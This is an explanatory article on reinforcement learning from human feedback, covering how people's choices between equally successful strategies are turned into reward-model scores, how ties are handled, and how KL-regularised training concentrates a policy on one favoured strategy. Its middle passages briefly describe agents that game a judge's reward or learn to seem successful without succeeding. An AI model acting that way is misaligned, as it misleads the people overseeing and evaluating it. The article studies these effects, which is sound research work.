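# How human preference feedback selects among equally successful strategies

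## Training an agent from human comparisons

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which clip came closer to a backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the training took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of the person's time. Many motions would count as a backflip, and the person's choices decided which one the robot learned.

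The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and AI companies now use it to train chatbots. With chatbots too, when two answers are both correct, the people comparing them have to choose on other grounds.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An *agent* (a program that steers a robot, plays a game or writes an answer) repeatedly observes its situation and acts. Its *policy* is its rule for picking actions, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. After acting, the agent receives a number called the *reward*, and the learning algorithm changes the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. A policy can mix several *strategies*, meaning recognisably distinct ways of doing a task. For example, a walking robot might hop on one leg in some attempts and stride on two in others.

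Someone has to define the reward that an agent learns to maximise. In an Atari game the score will do, but nobody has a good formula for judging from a robot's sensor readings whether it has scrambled an egg properly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that success is hard to define formally, and that an agent maximising a slightly wrong formula tends to exploit its loopholes. Demonstrations help only when a person can perform the task, which rules out tasks such as a backflip on one leg. But people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither specify nor perform. In 2011, two groups independently proposed inferring an agent's goal from such judgements, and the name RLHF appeared about a decade later.

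### The loop

The version that most later work builds on comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They run three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts in its environment, at first more or less at random, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more reward.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, out of the agent's behaviour and sends them to an *evaluator*, the person who says which is better. Each such judgement is one *comparison*.
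3. A *reward model*, a second neural network, learns from all the comparisons so far to give every moment of behaviour a score. These scores are the reward in the first process.

So the agent never trains directly on the evaluator's judgements. For the backflip, it went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, and the reward model scored all of it using what it had learned from those 900 judgements. Across the experiments, people saw less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model extended their preferences to the rest.

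*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the evaluator's screen, with two clips of the Atari game Qbert above four buttons: left is better, right is better, "It's a tie" and "Can't tell". For most tasks the evaluators were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the goal. They took three to five seconds over an average comparison, which is not much time to weigh anything subtle. The researchers judged the backflip clips themselves.

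Christiano and colleagues used comparisons rather than scores because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On the robot tasks, reward models trained to predict comparisons also worked much better than those trained to predict numerical scores, even when the true scores were available.

Evaluators have to keep providing comparisons while the agent learns. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent reached situations that no evaluator had judged, and the reward model's predictions there could be badly wrong. One agent learned to avoid losing points in the table-tennis game Pong but not to score any, and it played endless, identical rallies.

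The choice of which clips to show also affects the outcome. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models, usually three, and mostly asked people to compare pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed. This probably produced a fair number of pairs in which both clips were about equally good and the models did not yet consistently rank one higher. They called the selection rule crude, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

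### From choices to scores

Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}, \qquad R_i=\sum_t \hat r(o^i_t,a^i_t)$$

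The two clips are $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the evaluator prefers the first. At each time step $t$ of clip $i$, the agent observes $o^i_t$ and takes action $a^i_t$, and $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for that step. $R_i$ is the sum of these scores over clip $i$. The hats mark estimates, so $\hat P$ is the reward model's prediction of what the evaluator will choose.

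Suppose the first clip scores 0.405 more than the second. Then $e^{-0.405}$ is about 0.667, and the predicted probability is 1/1.667, or 60%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change it.

Training the reward model means adjusting $\hat r$ until its predictions match the recorded choices as well as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

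$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\mathcal D} \Big( m\log \hat P + (1-m)\log (1-\hat P) \Big)$$

$\mathcal D$ is the database of comparisons. Each entry holds two clips and a label $m$, which is 1 if the evaluator chose the first clip, 0 if the evaluator chose the second, and one half for a tie. $\hat P$ is short for the predicted probability that the first clip wins. The system discards pairs marked "Can't tell". The logarithm makes the penalty for confident mistakes large.

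To see what the loss does with a mild preference, take 100 comparisons between a tidy backflip and a ragged one, of which the tidy one wins 60. With no gap between the scores the average loss is 0.693. A gap of 0.405 brings it down to 0.673, which is the minimum, and a gap of 2 sends it up to 0.927. So the reward model that fits best reproduces the 60% and does not exaggerate it. (Christiano and colleagues also assume that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time. With that allowance, matching the 60% takes a slightly larger gap, about 0.45.)

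The database records which clip an evaluator preferred, but not why. An evaluator who picks the left clip because it looks tidier leaves the same record as one who picks it because the robot on the right fell over. Tie labels pull the reward gap between two clips towards zero, so they can keep taste out of the reward, but only if evaluators press the tie button when the clips differ just in style.

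The scores also measure how reliably people choose, not how much they care. If tidiness wins 60% of comparisons and staying upright wins 95%, the reward model will rightly give staying upright more weight. But if a single evaluator picks the tidy backflip every time, the fitted gap between tidy and untidy backflips can grow as large as the one between a backflip and a fall, even if that evaluator would call the difference in tidiness trivial.

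### Whole answers in place of clips

The method carried over to language models with few changes. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text from the internet, train it to follow instructions, fit a reward model to preferences between answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The policy is now the language model, and people compare whole answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula is the same, but it uses one score $r(x,y)$ for the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ instead of the sum of scores over a robot's clip. A gap of 0.405 between two answers' scores still means a 60% predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one.

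The objective gains a new term. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, give the standard form, in which training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\,r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. The reward model is $r_\phi$, and its own numbers $\phi$ stay fixed at this stage. $\mathbb E$ is an average over the training prompts $x$ and the policy's own answers $y$. $\pi_{\rm ref}$ is the *reference policy*, the model before preference training.

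The term with $\beta$ is the *KL penalty*, which grows as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x))$ over the trained policy's own answers. An answer that the trained policy gives three times as often as the reference policy did contributes $\log 3$, about 1.1, and one whose probability has not changed contributes nothing. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it started, and with $\beta=0$ only the reward model's scores count. Developers sometimes leave the penalty out, as Yin and colleagues did in their runs. How strongly the penalty holds back a favoured strategy depends on $\beta$ and on how often the reference policy already used that strategy.

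One variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. In the standard version, developers commonly fit the reward model once, on a large set of comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues went back to evaluators throughout training.

The interfaces for collecting comparisons have also changed. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes several, including an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with no midpoint. An evaluator who finds two answers equally good must still favor one. Most developers then reduce the ratings to a chosen answer and a rejected one, so an arbitrary choice and a strong preference can end up with the same label. According to Lambert, the reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into a single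 number.

### Comparisons beside automatic checks and model judges

Developers no longer rely only on human comparisons. For mathematics and programming, they increasingly use automatic checks, in which a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. For open-ended tasks, they may have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant kinds of supervision where no automatic check exists. Preference labels can also come from machines. According to Toloka's *Claude models explained*, Anthropic uses a set of written principles, which it calls a constitution, to help generate preference rankings automatically.

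Some developers skip preference feedback altogether. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the language model's reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous programmatic check, so a reward model would only have added noise. More often, developers use both kinds of reward. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon training recipe in which reasoning and coding with checkable rewards come early and RLHF comes last. The team put RLHF last because they most expected a model to game the reward when a judge scores an open-ended objective, and a late stage gives it less time to do so. That stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%. The team commissioned no new human annotation, so any human taste reached the model only through existing data and models.

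Yin and colleagues report that developers now use RLHF mainly for open-ended conversation, and their experiments suggest why it matters there. They trained copies of one small language model on identical prompts, using either an automatic check of the final answer or a reward model built from preference data. When the prompts were competition mathematics problems, the choice of reward made little difference. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 79.8% with the check and 78.8% with the reward model, and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, was 29.9% with the check and 34.3% with the reward model. When the prompts were broader questions from the web, accuracy was again similar (77.6% and 78.6%), but the win rate was 35.1% with the check and 47.8% with the reward model. Yin and colleagues conclude that the type of reward matters mostly when prompts allow answers to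 differ beyond the final result. A language model judged the open-ended test, so the win rates are stronger evidence that the answers differed than that people would prefer those from the reward model.

The largest developers still collect comparisons from people, though outsiders know little about how many. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) mentions paid workers who help improve its models through "preference selection". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions user interactions and data made by vendors and experienced professionals, but doesn't state whether any of it consists of comparisons. Lambert calls collecting preference data the most opaque part of the training that follows the initial text-prediction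 stage, and says a typical contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000.

The growth may well be outside human comparisons. A manager at the data company Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Much of that work is building simulated websites and other environments where agents practise tasks, rather than asking people which answer they prefer.

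Where comparisons do steer training, evaluators' preferences between equally successful strategies can steer it too. There are three claims about the effects of this bias. The first is that it makes agents safer, because evaluators favour behaviour they can follow, and such behaviour is easier to oversee. The second is that it worsens performance, because a better strategy that looks odd may lose comparisons until the agent drops it. The third is that it rewards appearances, because an evaluator with two short clips and a few seconds to compare them can judge only whether the agent seems to succeed, and an agent can learn to seem successful without succeeding.

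## When two strategies count as equally successful

All three claims are about equally successful strategies, so they depend on how success is defined. A *task measure* is a stated standard of success, such as a game score, the distance a robot travels or the number of tests a program passes. Two strategies are *equally successful* if they have the same value on the task measure, even if they differ in other ways. A *tie-breaking preference* is a systematic preference between equally successful strategies. For example, evaluators have one if they consistently choose a tidy backflip over a ragged one that also lands.

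Strategies can be equally successful without being equally good. If success is measured by distance, a robot that strides and one that drags itself along on its head are equally successful when they travel equally far, but a person may have good reasons to prefer the one that strides.

### Four kinds of tie

People call two strategies "about the same" in four different situations:

- In a *true tie*, nothing that anyone cares about differs. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from a dataset of Anthropic's, in which a user wants help with a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program. Ten reward models trained on the dataset put the average gap between the two scores at 0.0027.
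- In an *unmeasured difference*, the task measure omits something people want. Two programs pass the same tests, but only one is readable enough for another programmer to maintain.
- In a *near-tie*, one strategy is slightly better. One robot covers 10 metres and another 9.9, and most people watching would call it even.
- In an *apparent tie*, the evaluator cannot see the difference. Two robots look identical on screen, but the motors of one are working twice as hard, and the score includes a charge for effort.

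Strictly, two strategies are equally successful only in a true tie or when they differ in something the measure of success leaves out. In a true tie, choosing by taste does not harm the result. With an unmeasured difference, the evaluator's preference may be the only way for that difference to influence training. In a near-tie, the same preference can lead the evaluator to choose the slightly worse strategy. In an apparent tie, the evaluator misses a difference that matters and chooses on some other basis. This is most serious when one of the strategies has failed and the failure is not visible.

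On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two language models and can declare a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% among closely matched pairs, so even in those pairs visitors picked a winner about four times in five. Their choices may not reflect taste, since two models can have similar records overall while each wins on different questions.

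How often people vote for a draw also depends on the question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) covers votes from the same site under its later name, LMArena. Draws were relatively more common on the easiest questions (a risk ratio of 1.37, where 1 would mean no difference) and on the least subjective ones (1.35). On the most subjective questions, voters were more likely than usual to pick a winner. People seem more willing to declare a tie when they can check the answers than when the choice is largely a matter of taste.

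### How the 2017 instructions handled ties

Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors rules for breaking ties between clips of simulated robots. For the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker, the first priority was for the robot's centre to move to the right. If two clips were roughly tied on that, the contractor was to choose the one with the higher centre. For the four-legged Ant, standing upright came first, and speed to the right broke the tie if both robots were upright or neither was.

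These rules put a tie-breaking preference into the reward on purpose. If two Hoppers covered the same distance, contractors were supposed to choose the one that held itself higher. The rules for Swimmer and Cheetah, two other robots, included no tiebreaker and gave only the goal of moving right as fast as possible. Contractors who saw two equally fast Cheetahs could mark a tie or choose by their own taste.

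Contractors were told to press "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. In a pendulum-balancing task, two fallen pendulums were a tie, while a pendulum off the edge of the screen called for "can't tell". The system discards "can't tell" responses but trains on ties, so an evaluator who mistakes an apparent tie for a true one trains it on the false judgment that the two clips deserve equal scores. The Atari instructions made this mistake somewhat more likely by asking contractors to use "can't tell" only when truly confused.

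Christiano and colleagues also changed the task measure to match what people could see. The standard versions of the robot tasks subtract a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Torque doesn't show on video, so two gaits could look the same and earn different scores. They removed the penalty because a reward that included it would represent human preferences poorly. Two gaits that covered the same ground now counted as equally successful even if one strained the motors, although the owner of a real robot would still care about the difference.

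### What a tie label does to the scores

A tie label gives each clip half the weight in the loss. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the two clips' scores and $\hat P$ is the predicted probability that the first one wins, the loss for a single tie and its slope are

$$\ell_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac12\log \hat P-\tfrac12\log(1-\hat P),\qquad \frac{d\ell_{\text{tie}}}{d\Delta}=\tfrac12\tanh\frac{\Delta}{2}=\hat P-\tfrac12$$

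The slope measures how strongly the label pulls the scores together. It is 0.1 at a gap of 0.405, where the prediction is 60%, and 0.45 at a gap of 3. It can never exceed 0.5. If the scores are equal, the label has no effect.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) derives this pull for direct preference optimisation and uses the result to remove unwanted preferences. In one experiment, a small language model learned to recommend one of two hotels. A hotel's value depended on price, distance and star rating, plus some noise. Seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, correlated positively with value in the training data and negatively in the test data. The researchers added ties between hotel profiles that differed only in those details. The model chose the better hotel 74.6% of the time with 500 ties picked at random, and 92.1% of the time with the 500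 ties on which its scores differed most. But someone had to know beforehand which details were irrelevant, and people often disagree about that when judging a robot's gait or the style of an answer.

Tie labels can also help an agent learn the task itself. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added a separate penalty for pairs of clips labeled a tie, equal to the square of the difference between their predicted scores. A program supplied the labels, declaring a tie whenever two clips' true rewards differed by less than a tenth of the average for clips of that length. Adding the penalty to four existing methods raised performance by 27% on average across eight simulated tasks. On a ninth task, steering a ball to a target, fewer than 5% of comparisons had a winner. One of the existing methods scored about 1 on this task without the penalty and 677 with it, compared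 with 897 for an agent trained on the true reward. When the ball misses the target in both clips, the tie label trains the reward model to give them similar scores.

Including ties doesn't always help. *RENEW* (2026) compared including and excluding ties when training models to predict how a maze, a sliding puzzle and the box-pushing game Sokoban respond to moves. The effect was small and inconsistent. In Sokoban, including ties lowered one method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 and raised another's from 0.078 to 0.085, with margins of error of around 0.02. Ties may matter most when comparisons with a winner are scarce. In both studies, a program supplied the labels and reported every tie it found. People may not report every tie, since they can prefer one of two equally successful strategies.

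### When evaluators must choose

Many interfaces for comparing chatbot answers, such as the eight-point scale without a midpoint, don't allow a tie. What happens then depends on how people choose when they have no preference on the merits. Suppose 100 evaluators compare a tidy backflip with a ragged one. Twelve think the tidy one is better, eight think the ragged one is better, and 80 think they are equally good. The gap that the Bradley-Terry model fits depends heavily on what happens to those 80:

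| What happens to the 80 | Share for the tidy backflip | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| They press "tie", and each tie counts as half a win | 52% | 0.08 |
| They must choose, and do so at random | 52% | 0.08 |
| They press "tie", and the developer discards ties | 60% | 0.41 |
| They must choose, and all pick the tidy one | 92% | 2.44 |

Liu, Ge and Zhu analysed the case in which people choose at random. They assume that the true preferences follow an extension of the Bradley-Terry model with a parameter $\theta\ge 1$ for how readily people see a tie:

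$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+\theta e^{r_2}}$$

The scores of the two answers are $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the probability of a tie is 1 minus the combined probability of the two possible wins. With $\theta=1$ there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary one. In the backflip example, $\theta$ is about 9.2 and the gap is 0.22, almost three times the 0.08 in the table. It has been proved that when people break ties at random, a model fitted to forced choices always understates how strong preferences are.

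If people break ties systematically, the bias can go the other way. In the last row, 80 evaluators who saw no difference in quality produce a gap of 2.44, not far below the gap of about 3 that would result if staying upright won 95% of comparisons.

### A clip is not an episode

Success usually depends on an *episode*, one complete attempt at a task, but the contractors in 2017 saw clips of only a second or two. Two Walkers may cover the same distance in a clip but differ greatly over the episode because one is about to topple. An evaluator who picks the steadier one could be predicting that the other will fall, even if the choice seems to be based on looks.

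Even comparing whole episodes can mislead when rewards depend on chance. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes one policy that earns a reward of 1 in 10% of episodes and nothing in the rest, and another that always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average but loses 90% of comparisons between single episodes.

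They also prove that preferences between policies can form a cycle, even if evaluators always pick the attempt with the higher reward. This can happen among policies that are equally successful on average. Suppose policy A earns 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B earns 1, 6 or 8, and C earns 3, 5 or 7. Each averages 5, but A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. So when evaluators choose one policy's attempts more often than another's, that doesn't by itself show that they have a tie-breaking preference, since the evaluators here consider only reward.

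### Judging rewards or judging decisions

The standard formula assumes that people judge a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions are. Their measure is *regret*, the amount of future reward that the agent's choices give up compared with the best possible choices. The two models are

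$$P_{\text{partial return}}[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2)}},\qquad \Sigma_i=\sum_t r^i_t$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1))}},\qquad \text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $r^i_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip $i$. $V^*(s_t)$ is the total reward an agent would collect from situation $s_t$ on if it always acted as well as possible. $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the same total if it first takes action $a_t$. A perfect decision has zero regret. If every action has a predictable result, a clip's regret simplifies to $V^*(s_{\text{start}})-(\Sigma+V^*(s_{\text{end}}))$, so it depends on where the agent starts and ends as well as the reward it collects on the way.

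The partial-return and regret models make different predictions about a van driving on a grid. The van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination, so its best possible total from any square is minus the number of steps left. Two clips start with the van five steps away. In the first, it drives two steps towards the destination and ends three away. In the second, it drives two steps in the wrong direction and ends seven away. The van scores −2 in each clip, so the partial-return model predicts a 50-50 split. The regret of the first clip is $-5-(-2-3)=0$ and that of the second is $-5-(-2-7)=4$, so the regret model predicts that about 98% of evaluators choose the first clip.

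The two models can also favour opposite clips. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The second car loses points for the scrape, so the car about to hit the wall has the higher partial return.

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real choices by teaching people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards in dollars, and asking them to compare short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in collected reward, people tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

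This is good evidence that people look beyond the reward in a clip, but the regret model predicts their choices only modestly better than partial return does. Its loss corresponds to a typical probability of roughly 57% for the choices people actually made, compared with 54% for partial return. In a later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the same group judged that partial return is rarely accurate for clips and that regret, though better, doesn't describe everyone's preferences.

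The interface affects which preference model fits people's choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed one group each clip's partial return and another group its regret, without telling either group to use the numbers. Each group's choices moved towards the measure it saw. Training people to judge by one of the two measures also worked, while rewording the question had a clear effect only in some cases. Christiano and colleagues had told their contractors, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," and had told those judging Atari clips to ignore how the agent got into its situation. Both rules probably moved choices towards partial return and made ties more likely between clips that differed mainly in what would happen after they ended.

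The regret model also assumes that evaluators recognise good decisions, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true where people lack expertise. An evaluator may mistake a good move in an unfamiliar strategy for an error and prefer a familiar strategy that achieves as much. This preference also breaks a tie, but it comes from wrongly predicting where the move will lead rather than from taste.

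### Indifference and disagreement

A 50-50 split looks like a tie, but may be nothing of the kind. Half the evaluators might love a terse answer and half might hate it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot separate three explanations of such a split: passing whims, lasting camps and hidden ties. Two further kinds of data can, as the extreme cases show:

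| Source of the 50-50 split | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People press "tie" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference, but it changes from moment to moment | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps have firm, opposite preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, and people choose at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking each person the same question twice helps show whether people are split into firm camps. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, $\tau$, as how much people's average answers differ, and show that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person's repeated answers differ, equals $\tau/2$. For two firm camps that difference is one half, so $\tau=1$. Letting people choose a tie shows whether they are indifferent. Telling all three cases apart requires both repeated questions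 and a tie option. In their tests on artificial data, a program had to decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the answer or ask for more information. It did little better than guessing when it had only anonymous forced choices.

Real disagreement is common in data for training chatbots. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counted the pairs of answers where evaluators disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. The disagreements made up about 39% of one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% of another, HelpSteer2.

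The standard reward model gives two answers equal scores whether evaluators are indifferent or evenly divided. If 52 people prefer one answer and 48 prefer the other, the fitted gap between their scores is 0.08, the same as for the two backflips that 80 out of 100 evaluators thought were equally good.

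## How a slight preference becomes a single strategy

When evaluators prefer one strategy in 60% of comparisons, a well-fitted reward model reproduces that rate, but a policy trained on the reward model may use the strategy in 98% of its attempts. Most of this increase follows from the policy's training objective, as a short calculation shows.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose training could find the policy that maximises the objective exactly. Take a single prompt or starting position, and let $y$ stand for a whole behaviour, such as one answer or one attempt at a backflip. The objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

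$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)}$$

Now define a particular policy, $\pi^*$, which multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\rm ref}(y))+\beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

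$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So $\pi^*$ scores higher than every other policy.

This formula is well known. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to ask whether the best policy would use several good behaviours or only one. Dividing the probability of one behaviour by that of another removes $Z$ and leaves the odds between them:

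$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(A)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

The same formula gives the odds between two strategies if all the behaviours within each strategy have the same score.

If A and B have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 for any value of $\beta$, so the odds stay as they were in the reference policy. If the rewards differ, even a small gap can change the odds enormously when $\beta$ is small, because the exponent is the gap divided by $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a gap of 0.1 with $\beta=0.001$, a setting they describe as common. If the reference policy used both behaviours equally often, the best policy uses the higher-scoring one more than $10^{43}$ times as often as the other.

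### What happens to a 60% preference

Suppose evaluators prefer strategy A to an equally successful strategy B in 60% of comparisons. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or 0.405, so the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of using A rather than B by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, this factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The table shows how often the best policy uses A, depending on how often the reference policy did.

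| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Reference share 50% | Reference share 10% | Reference share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 46% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 86% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97% |

The policy matches the evaluators' 60% in only one cell, where $\beta=1$ and the reference policy used each strategy equally often. At $\beta=0.05$, the policy uses A almost every time, even if the reference policy used it only once in a hundred attempts.

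Without a penalty, the formula no longer applies, and the best policy uses A every time, whether evaluators preferred it in 51% of comparisons or 99%. The robots that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 had no such penalty, since they had no reference policy to stay close to. Once such an agent stops using B, evaluators no longer see B in its clips and cannot vote for it.

For any two behaviours, there is a value of $\beta$ at which they are equally common. If A starts at 10%, that value is $0.405/\ln 9$, or about 0.18, and A overtakes B only if the penalty is weaker than this. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with two good behaviours, one with a higher reward but a lower reference probability. The predicted switch was at about 0.132, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10. They describe $\beta$ as a knob for choosing between the higher-reward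 behaviour and the more familiar one.

People often prefer what is familiar (*typicality bias*), and a reference policy that learned from human examples probably uses familiar strategies more often. If so, both factors in the formula favour the same strategy.

The way an interface handles ties affects the trained policy much more than the reward model. In the earlier backflip example, the tidy backflip's share of the votes was 52%, 60% or 92%, depending on how the interface treated the 80 evaluators who saw no difference. With $\beta=0.1$ and a policy that starts out producing both backflips equally often, a 52% share of the votes leads to tidy backflips in 69% of attempts after training, and a 60% share leads to 98%. With a 92% share, the ragged backflip appears about once in 40 billion attempts.

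These figures are for the policy that training approaches, and a real run may stop well before reaching it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out that developers rarely train language models until they stop changing. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged. Developers who rescale the reward model's scores without adjusting $\beta$ therefore change the relative strength of the penalty, perhaps without intending to.

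### What becomes of the minority

The 60% may come from 60 evaluators who always prefer A and 40 who always prefer B. The fitted gap is still 0.405. If the policy starts out using A and B equally often and $\beta=0.1$, it ends up using B in only 1.7% of its attempts, even though 40% of the evaluators always prefer B.

This outcome is defensible if the policy has no information about which strategy a user prefers. Always using A then satisfies 60% of people, while a 60-40 mixture satisfies only 52% on average ($0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4$). The outcome is harder to defend if users can ask for several answers and choose one, or if the policy could obtain information about their preferences. In those cases, the minority's strategy is worth keeping, but training has nearly removed it.

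A strong penalty does not necessarily protect minority preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes a "preference collapse" that occurs when the reference policy almost always gives one of two answers. In the table's last column, a strategy that a 60% majority of evaluators prefers gets a share of 1.5% with $\beta=1$, because the reference policy used it only 1% of the time.

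Whether a KL penalty prevents noticeable *mode collapse*, the concentration of a policy on one or a few of many acceptable behaviours, depends on the size of $\beta$. Some researchers argue that the penalty does prevent collapse, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every behaviour some probability, so does the best policy. This result is correct, and it follows from the formula above because an exponential is never zero. But it rules out only complete collapse, since a behaviour's probability can be above zero and still be far too small for anyone ever to see the behaviour.

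Developers often train agents with an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for unpredictable behaviour. This is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference policy that chooses every action equally often, so small reward gaps again have exponential effects.

### Concentration when the rewards are equal

According to the formula, equally rewarded strategies should keep their original odds, but in practice they often don't. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer with either 1 or 2 at random, and gave both answers the same reward. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. In most runs it was 1, which the model had favoured at the start. The best policy would have kept the starting odds, so something in training must have changed them.

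Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, which is the average reward over the policy's own attempts. An outcome that the policy produces more often therefore contributes more to each update. In a simplified setting where the policy picks an outcome directly, they prove that

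$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}=p_A\,a_A-p_B\,a_B$$

Here $t$ is training time, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the current probabilities of the two outcomes, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are their *advantages*, meaning how far each outcome's reward exceeds the current average. If the advantages are equal and positive, the more common outcome pulls further ahead.

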